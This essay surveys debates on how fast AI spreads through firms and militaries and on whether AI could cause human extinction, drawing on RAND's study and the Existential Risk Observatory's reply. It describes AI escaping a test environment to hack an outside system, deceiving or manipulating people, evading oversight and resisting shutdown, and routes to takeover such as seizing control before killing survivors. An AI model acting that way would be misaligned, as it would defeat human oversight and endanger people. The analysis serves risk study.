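The United States, by contrast, emphasizes the race to AGI. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society describes this emphasis as assuming that the race is decisive, that its winner gets a permanent advantage, and that the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account is incomplete. The Cipher Brief, a national security site, contrasts America's privately financed pursuit of superintelligence with China's construction of AI infrastructure for industry.

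The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that China also invests in AGI. The Cipher Brief itself warns against treating Chinese AI as the product of a single central plan, since Chinese AI companies earn money in different ways. Zhipu AI gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, while MiniMax gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad.

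American policy is also mixed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 never mentions AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, called AGI an arbitrary term, and asked for evidence-based strategies for deploying and adopting AI. Horowitz and Kahn, however, read the plan as still devoted to frontier AI and a race for dominance. Even Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, moved some way toward the skeptics that summer. He and Selina Xu argued in a New York Times article, discussed in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI.

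The importance of this difference in emphasis depends partly on the size of the American lead. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the leading AI chips, as saying in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang wanted to keep selling chips to China, so he had a reason to play down the lead. If he was still roughly right, whoever uses the models best will gain more than whoever finishes one first.

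### Adoption in 2026

The best American evidence comes from a Census Bureau survey of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, analyzes answers from November 2025 to January 2026. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share using AI was 50 to 60 percent. Use was also shallow, with 57 percent of adopting firms using AI in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Employees used it mainly to write, analyze documents and search for information.

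The firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. It had reached that level by August 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. Adoption grew steadily, by four percentage points in about eight months, but much more slowly than the models improved.

Large companies have moved faster, but with little effect on their earnings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this for firms that have bought the technology but not yet reorganized around it. Delay may also explain part of the gap, since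 a firm pays for a new system before it benefits.

Software is a harder test of the skeptics' argument, because programmers adopted AI early and need few permits. Even there, much of the gain doesn't reach customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If 2.8 times the coding activity meant that coding went 2.8 times as fast, then by the bottleneck formula a 1.3-fold increase in releases would imply that coding made up a little over a third of the work. This is only a rough illustration, since more activity can also mean more code that nobody needed.

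Figures on users and revenue suggest that AI is spreading quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that 62 percent of Americans reported using generative AI at work or in private life in May 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

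Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who point to AI's user numbers confuse deployment, which gives millions of users access overnight, with diffusion, which depends on how much those users do with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, by their figures, had only 200 million a year later. In his talk, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes each of those hours 25 percent more productive.

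Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers who pay that much must be using AI heavily or expect to do so soon, and few will keep paying for years for something that does not help. The Census survey counts each firm once, however much it spends on AI. The number of firms using AI can therefore grow slowly while sales grow very fast, if a minority of firms are using far more AI than before. Those firms could change the economy quickly if they took business from slower competitors. The 2026 data show AI spreading across firms at an ordinary pace, but they cannot rule out rapid change of this kind.

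### Could AI do the work of adoption?

People in the urgent camp reply that AI, unlike any earlier technology, might do much of the work of adopting it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might connect itself to a company's old databases, rewrite the procedures and teach the staff. Companies now pay people to do this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their needs. If AI can replace those engineers, it removes one of the barriers that skeptics expect to slow its spread.

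Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report a case that gives this reply some support. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then had GPT-5 select the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically without millions of people having to learn a new habit.

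Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the barriers that are hardest to remove lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. An agent could draft a plan to modernize it but could not provide the money or make the parties agree. Their response is convincing for hospitals, courts and aviation, where the law requires human approval. It is much weaker for a new company that builds its business around AI from the start and has no existing departments to persuade.

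They also assume a limit on what AI can become. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, points out that their account of how people and machines will divide work does not apply to superintelligence, because they consider the usual concept of it incoherent. A reader who finds the concept coherent has less reason to expect that people will stay in charge of every slow step.

### Danger before diffusion

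Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That gives society many chances to intervene, but the argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside an AI company, which uses its own models before it sells them. Such a company faces few of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital, because its employees already know how to work with AI, it owns or rents the computers, and it can usually act without a regulator's permission. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most powerful systems do their research inside the company, and the danger does not depend on how widely customers have adopted AI.

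In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that did not depend on any customer adopting AI. CNAS describes it as the first publicly known case in which AI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without authorization and hacked into an outside system.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in response that a system which improves its own design still cannot overcome external limits, such as the need for real-world experience. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

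The outside limits they describe matter more for some kinds of power than for others. A country cannot double its industrial output until its factories, power companies and regulators change, however capable its best model is. A cyberattack, by contrast, needs only a capable system and a network connection. Horowitz and Kahn's program of training and procurement could help a government get more from AI over the next ten years, but it would offer little protection against a model that is still inside the company that built it.

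## How armed forces take up new technology

Before using a new model, an army has to buy it, connect it to classified networks, test it and teach thousands of people to work differently. Many skeptics therefore expect armed forces to adopt AI more slowly than firms do. If they are right, the first country to build AGI could not quickly turn it into military power.

Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology partly because they rarely find out whether they have fallen behind. A firm with outdated methods loses customers, but an army may go decades without the kind of war that would expose its mistakes. Failed experiments can also get people killed, and new methods threaten the standing of officers who mastered the old ones. Even small changes can take years. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, according to *Confronting the Barriers to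 AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, by former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz's doubts about AGI grew out of his earlier work on weapons. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz 2010) sets out a theory of why some military innovations spread quickly and others slowly. In this theory, adoption capacity is the money and organizational change a military needs to use an innovation. The money buys or builds equipment, and the organizational change covers recruiting, training and operations. A country can therefore own a weapon and still fail to adopt the way of fighting that makes it effective.

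The process starts at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when one country's actions show the others what an innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other governments can then copy the innovation, try to counter it, or adjust their alliances.

The financial cost of a military innovation depends mainly on the price of each unit, and it falls if the technology also has civilian buyers. Expensive innovations spread slowly and favor countries that are already powerful, because few others can afford them. Cheap innovations threaten the leading powers. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change also spread slowly, but they favor the countries that can reorganize. The first country to do so successfully keeps its lead longer, because rivals cannot catch up just by buying the same equipment.

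| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Rich states gain, and other rich states can follow. Example: nuclear weapons | Rich and adaptable states gain, and their lead lasts longest. Example: aircraft carriers |
| Low cost | The innovation spreads fast, established powers lose ground, and the first user's lead is short | Adaptable groups gain even if they are poor, and others find them hard to copy. Example: suicide terrorism |

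Horowitz also studied battleships, which fall in the middle on both measures. He expects a military to change more easily if it defines its mission broadly, spends money on experiments and is young. His theory is that organizations become rigid as they age, and he counts a military's age from the country's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war.

*Book Review*, a critique in a student journal, objects that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capacity. An analyst could explain every success by the military's capacity and cite the success as proof of that capacity. The critique also points out that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A government that wants a weapon badly enough may find the means, and the theory does not account for how badly governments want weapons. This is a serious gap for predictions about AGI,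 because a government that thought its survival depended on AI might change much faster than its record suggests.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Training an advanced model takes costly hardware, but the finished model is software, which can spread more easily. If armies mostly use AI that companies develop for civilian customers, many countries will get it and early users will have only a short lead. If the most useful military systems come from secret defense research, the lead will last longer.

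How much a military must change to adopt AI depends on how it uses it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to sort through drone video. It did not threaten any high-status job, so Horowitz considered it relatively easy to adopt. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of drones would be much harder in an air force led by fighter pilots. He blamed bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself.

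The 2018 article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, so it applies to AGI only by analogy. Its theory also supports more than one conclusion about a race to AGI. If militaries had to reorganize deeply to use AGI well, its first owner could not exploit it quickly, but the first military to reorganize would have an advantage that rivals would struggle to copy.

### How long the aircraft carrier took

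The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at battleship warfare, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

Even the United States took a long time to adapt to the aircraft carrier. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. In 1932 the *Lexington* simulated an air raid on Pearl Harbor, nine years before Japan carried out a real one. The official evaluations focused on operational shortcomings. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, one of the navy's more forward-looking officers, still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. When Japan attacked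 in December 1941, the navy had seven carriers, but its doctrine still centered on battleships.

The attack on Pearl Harbor left carriers as the US Navy's main offensive weapon in the Pacific. They won at Midway in June 1942 despite poor coordination between squadrons. The navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet* around Guadalcanal later that year. Its carriers had been operating alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and no common defensive doctrine. In March 1943 Admiral King's staff circulated analyses of these failures. New doctrine that summer let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining the crews. By early 1944 the navy had a task force of many carriers that could attack and defend as a single unit.

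Effective use of carriers came about 26 years after their invention and 15 years after the Panama exercise, but only a little over two years after Pearl Harbor. Skeptics can point to the long gap between having a technology and knowing how to fight with it. The same history shows, however, that war can close the gap quickly, at least for a navy that already has the ships, the pilots and years of exercises. Japan had better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots in 1941, but it lost this advantage because it trained replacements slowly and its doctrine was rigid. Jones concludes that whether a technology proves useful depends on institutions. Carriers, though, took years to build, while an army can replace an AI model over a network.

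### From a capable model to a fielded one

Before a headquarters can use a model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets, it needs data that is scattered across systems whose owners may refuse to share it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave military departments 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data, according to a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. A May 2021 memorandum had already required these catalogs.

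The model must also run on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. Before anyone can use it there, an official must grant an authority to operate, a formal decision that the system is secure enough for that network. A second office may then repeat the review for its own network. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's approvals instead. A model can also be out of date by the time the contract is signed.

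Military AI is harder to test than business AI because an enemy will try to fool it, as US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance system. Equipment also limits performance. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A drone that had to reason about what it saw would take far longer than combat allows.

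After that, the headquarters needs doctrine, a military's agreed methods of fighting. Somebody has to decide who checks the model's suggestions and what evidence is enough to approve a strike. Units must then practice, and commanders must learn when to trust the system. They may ignore a tool they cannot predict or explain, or trust one too much because it is fluent. A better model may help with testing and trust, but data owners will still have to agree to share their data, and both sides will still have to agree on contract terms.

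### Whether automation needs more human judgment

Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech thinks a more basic limit, the need for human judgment, would remain even if the Pentagon removed these obstacles. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025) divides military decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors already do much of the observing, and automated weapons can do much of the acting. AI adds prediction, which uses data to fill in missing information. But people still have to judge which goals matter, what risks are acceptable and when a prediction is good enough to act on. Lindsay concludes that automated warfare depends even more on people.

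Targeting shows how automation can raise the demand for human judgment. Palantir, a software company, makes the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform in development since 2017. An official quoted by Steckler says that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. One officer approving 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each. At that rate, a military needs many more people to check the targets, or it will check them less carefully.

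Lindsay's argument depends on his belief that machines cannot exercise judgment. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. Anyone who expects AGI also expects machines to handle much of the judgment that officers now exercise. Governments might still insist that people choose the goals and take responsibility, but that would be a decision about authority, and they could change it under pressure.

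### What the Pentagon has done

The Pentagon's record before 2026 largely supports the skeptics. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that its AI policy was overdue. The deputy secretary had ordered the policy in February 2022, but it was still a draft in June 2024, as was the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI adoption strategy. These findings cover only policy and planning documents, so they do not prove that useful tools were also late.

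In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office from the senior leadership into the research and development organization. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, warned that the military would take this as a sign that AI was still a research project. Radha Iyengar Plumb had run the office, so she had a personal connection to the dispute. She and Horowitz described the Pentagon as caught in a "scaling trap", with impressive pilots that never reach wide use. But they also cited a successful program to connect information from across the armed forces for commanders. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. The developers had worked directly with users and changed procedures along with the software.

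In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He set up seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management and AI tools for all three million personnel, and demanded a first demonstration of each within six months. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system does what people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law, but Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defense law for 2026 imposed binding requirements at the same time.

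Since then, the use of AI office tools has grown very fast. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. That is about 43 percent of a workforce of 3.5 million, and the growth was much faster than the spread of AI among American firms. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that staff use the tools for jobs such as writing personnel evaluations and award citations, and that in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on classified networks.

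These numbers suggest that armies are not always slower than firms to adopt new technology. But like ChatGPT's user totals, they do not measure how heavily people use the tools or how good the results are. In August 2026, seven months after the memorandum, Steckler judged that military AI was still far from its transformative potential. Most of it was narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

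### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that armies can adapt quickly. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes AI-assisted drone coordination that went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. Russia and Ukraine now each produce millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Most are small drones, which Steckler says are mostly only as good as their human pilots. When jamming cut the radio links, both sides began steering some drones through fiber-optic cables, a low-tech fix that kept the pilot in control. The war therefore shows that armies can adopt cheap drones fast, but it is weaker evidence of how fast they can hand decisions to AI.

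Adoption-capacity theory can explain much of this. Drones are cheap and use commercial parts, so many countries and armed groups can get them. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, fired drones costing perhaps $20,000 at American ships. The US Navy shot them down with missiles that cost $2 million each.

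The 2026 war with Iran tested a much more expensive military. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Anthropic had signed its Pentagon agreement only in July 2025. Singh (2026) writes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that Hegseth moved to exclude the company in February 2026, after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commanders already depended on the model so heavily that the administration was prepared to force the company to keep supplying it.

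Still, the campaign did not speed up as much as the software did. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, while the system could process 5,000 a day. The supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting may have limited the pace. Steckler adds that American forces struggled to achieve favorable strategic results through the bombing. The Iran war is strong evidence that armies can quickly adopt AI for work they already do, but it does little to show that AI has changed how they fight.

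In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn warned in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces worldwide were rapidly adopting AI while talks on its responsible use floundered. Only 35 countries, not including the United States or China, endorsed the final document of that month's summit in Spain, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. The warning is consistent with Horowitz's complaint that the Pentagon is too slow, since an army can lag behind what AI makes possible and still move faster than diplomats can agree on rules.

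### Does slow uptake lower the risk?

Slow uptake lowers the risk only if armies use the time well. Testing can catch a system that mistakes civilians for soldiers, and a gradual rollout gives rivals time to understand what has changed. For this reason, Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and oversight rather than abolish them. But if staff are already using AI, delay in writing the rules makes accidents more likely.

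Much of the delay also happens only once. Maven took years to build, but once the platform and its users were in place, the military could add a far more capable language model. Hegseth's 30-day rule would make such upgrades routine. Doctrine and training would still take longer, but the time an army needed for its first AI system is a poor guide to how long the next will take.

War would remove many of the remaining barriers. Steckler expects a total war against a country like China to bring money, quick reviews and broad support for AI, though the armed forces still could not instantly replace Chinese drone parts or easily combine complex systems. They would then adopt AI fastest when they had the least time to test it. Slow uptake is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform armies within months in peacetime, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay cautious in a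 major war.

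## The argument that human extinction is very hard to cause

Slow adoption affects how soon AI could do great harm, but it does not limit how severe that harm could be. Other skeptics doubt that AI could kill every human being, even if a capable and hostile one existed.

The claim they dispute gained wide attention in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not describe how AI would cause extinction. Three years later, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, still found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

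Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to supply the scenarios themselves. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist, retold the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

### How the RAND team tested the claim

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer expected this to hold because he thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. He and his colleagues then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction,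 because some people would survive it.

This method turns a vague fear into quantities that anyone can check, such as numbers of warheads and tons of gas. A superintelligent system would face the same constraints. But the method can refute the hypothesis more easily than confirm it, because one workable scenario would refute it, and even if all three scenarios failed, there could be a fourth that nobody on the team had thought of.

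### Nuclear weapons

The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). (The team analyzed scenarios and did not hold a wargame, despite the article's title.) A government could give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could use false technical signals or propaganda about an adversary to deceive the people who make those decisions. Or it could break into the control systems, probably through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards were weak. The team thought strict safeguards prevented AI from causing a nuclear attack "at present", but warned that this could change if governments built AI into the decision chain or an AI gained unauthorized access.

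Vermeer supposes that an AI could launch every nuclear weapon in the world. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. To kill 8.2 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill about 680,000, and much of humanity lives in places too thinly populated for that. Survivors would face radioactive fallout and a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even explosions over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. He adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. His team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

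The comparison with the meteor is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that a nuclear war would fall short of one known mass extinction, not how much ash people could survive. Crops can also fail from cold without any radiation. Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "probably" leave survivors, and this evidence supports no stronger claim. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that lists both dangers as extinction threats this century, though it considers both unlikely.

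### Engineered pathogens

The team took disease more seriously. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But an attacker would have to obtain or design the pathogens, produce them, turn them into weapons and release them in many places. People would notice, and some communities would cut themselves off. The attacker would then have to find and kill the people in them too.

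An AI trying to cause human extinction with a disease would need robots or people to do the physical work. Robots would be an option only if machines able to do many kinds of physical work had become common. In the paper's scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack. Either way, as people died, the power stations and data centers that keep the AI running "would almost certainly shut down", according to the paper, as quoted by The Sociable. The AI might therefore stop working before it reached the last survivors, a problem that a human terrorist would not have. The researchers could not determine whether an extinction by disease was likely, and they wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

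Popular accounts often leave out the problem of delivery. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz, repeats the claim that a gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". A gallon may well contain enough lethal doses for everyone, but no known method would deliver one to each person on Earth, including people on remote islands and in submarines, so the number of doses is a very poor measure of the risk of extinction.

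### The arithmetic of survivors

If a cause kills a share *f* of a population *N*, the number of survivors is:

Survivors = *N* × (1 − *f*)

With a world population of 8.2 billion, even an extremely high death rate leaves many people alive.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity to leave fewer people than that.

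A disease also can kill only the people it reaches, however lethal it is. If it reached 99.9 percent of people and killed 99.9 percent of those, about 99.8 percent of the population would die and 16 million people would survive. If it killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000, there would still be 820,000 survivors.

Combining several methods improves the attacker's odds. If three disasters each killed 99 percent of the people still alive, 82 million people would survive the first, 820,000 the second and 8,200 the third. The RAND report considers such combinations and notes that a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers. But this calculation holds only if each disaster is equally dangerous to whoever is left. A remote community that escapes the first epidemic because it has no visitors would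 probably escape the second for the same reason.

The survivors' chances also depend on where they are. If the 820,000 were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 of them, surrounded by the dead and without electricity or running water. If they lived together in isolated farming and fishing communities, they would have a much better chance. The paper itself warns that a viable population could still die out later, because a small and impoverished humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Counting survivors on the day after an attack therefore understates the danger somewhat.

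### Heating the planet

The RAND team examined the malicious use of geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, usually to limit warming. They found that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer calculates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would leave no place on Earth where people could live.

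The comparison with plastic shows that industry can handle such quantities, but plastic makers do not have to hide their work. To make 300 megatons in ten years, an AI's factories would have to produce about 82,000 tons a day. The AI would need raw materials, electricity and workers, and it would have to get past international monitoring of these gases. Because the gases last so long, it could produce them more slowly, but it would then have to keep the secret for longer. If it stored the gas to release all at once, it would need somewhere to keep hundreds of megatons.

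Of the three routes, this one came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. The team wrote that it "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Humans could also attempt such a plot without AI.

### Four things an AI would need

The authors concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

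- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan in time
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Governments can watch for signs that AI is acquiring these abilities. The risk would rise if a nuclear power let AI take part in launch decisions, if robots able to do general physical work became common, or if power stations and data centers could run for long periods without staff. Some signs are already visible. Vermeer notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that scheme and deceive. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would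 first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The first requirement, an objective to cause extinction, is the most open to dispute. Many people who fear AI expect it to kill people while pursuing some other aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories and kills people in the process. RAND researchers argue that extinction would not happen by accident because finishing the job takes sustained effort. That is convincing for a disease or a secret gas plant, but less so for a machine that already controls the world's land and energy, which could let people starve without planning their extinction.

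### What the authors conclude and advise

The RAND team concluded that each route to extinction would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. It did not show that extinction was impossible, and it gave no probability for it. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, and he considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

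Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a human. He also wants more research on AI safety, which he thinks is worth funding even if one doubts the extinction risk, because the same work would prevent smaller but more certain harms.

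Vermeer rejects calls to shut down AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This does not follow from the team's calculations about warheads and gases. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the team was skeptical that estimates of its likelihood were useful for policy. His advice therefore relies on an unstated judgment that the chance is small enough to accept. His argument is also weaker against a temporary pause, which would delay most of the benefits rather than give them up.

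### The reply that takeover comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that studies and publicizes such risks, answered RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. It mainly argues that an AI could take control before trying to kill everyone. Conquerors usually take power by showing overwhelming strength and disabling enough of the opposition, and an AI that did the same could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

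The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with a population of about 9 million, then surrendered. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity, but Germany took control of the Netherlands after an attack that killed about 0.013 percent of its population. The Observatory adds that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs through the media so that they did not resist at all, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed.

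An AI that governed people would avoid many of the obstacles that RAND identified. It could order people to build the chemical plants openly, and to build robots and automatic power stations so that it could survive without them. An online commenter defending the article's argument pointed out that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, so it would not need to hurry. An AI would also have reason to seek control first because, as RAND found, it would shut itself down if it killed its maintainers too early.

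AI could also take over without a weapon, in ways that none of RAND's three scenarios covers. People could give up authority step by step, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. David Krueger, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we are handing over more and more power to it". Broad and Metz mention a version in which AI hoards the world's resources and leaves people without food, housing or medicine.

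### How far each argument reaches

RAND researchers have shown that killing everyone in a single campaign would be very difficult with known methods. Intelligence alone does not create more warheads, and an AI with a clever plan would still have to reach people who live far from everyone else. Anyone who claims that an AI could quickly kill everyone with one weapon needs to explain how it would kill the last million survivors.

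The Observatory has shown that this finding does not settle how likely extinction is. People are hard to kill while they are still free to fight back, hide and turn off machines, but RAND's estimates would no longer apply if an AI took those freedoms away.

But the Observatory has not shown that takeover is easy, and it acknowledges that its scenario is speculative. The Rotterdam example is a weak guide. Germany had an army in the Netherlands, and the Dutch could surrender to an enemy they expected to let most of them live. People who believed an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to surrender. German rule also ended after five years, because the Netherlands had allies abroad. An AI that controlled the world would face no outside army, but it would first have to defeat or deceive every major power, including those with nuclear weapons.

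An AI also could not count on unlimited time. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of regaining control, an AI would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping control for a century and less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it for 500 years. A competent AI would try to reduce that 1 percent, and might succeed. But the claim that it would be in no hurry assumes that its control is already permanent, which is the hardest part of the scenario to establish.

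One critic in the online discussion also complained that the Observatory had offered no concrete strategy of its own. Another thought it had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The second objection is fair to RAND, which answered the question it set, but it does not justify using RAND's answer to dismiss the danger of losing control. RAND's critics still have to explain how an AI would gain control against opposition, which depends on what AI systems can do and how governments respond.

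### What a defense planner has to prepare for

The debate involves three outcomes. Mass death means very many people die but the survivors still govern themselves. Permanent loss of control means people can never again overrule an AI, even if most of them are alive. Extinction means nobody is left. Researchers often use "existential catastrophe" for more than one of these. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it inadequate to define the term simply as human extinction. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" as a risk in its own right.

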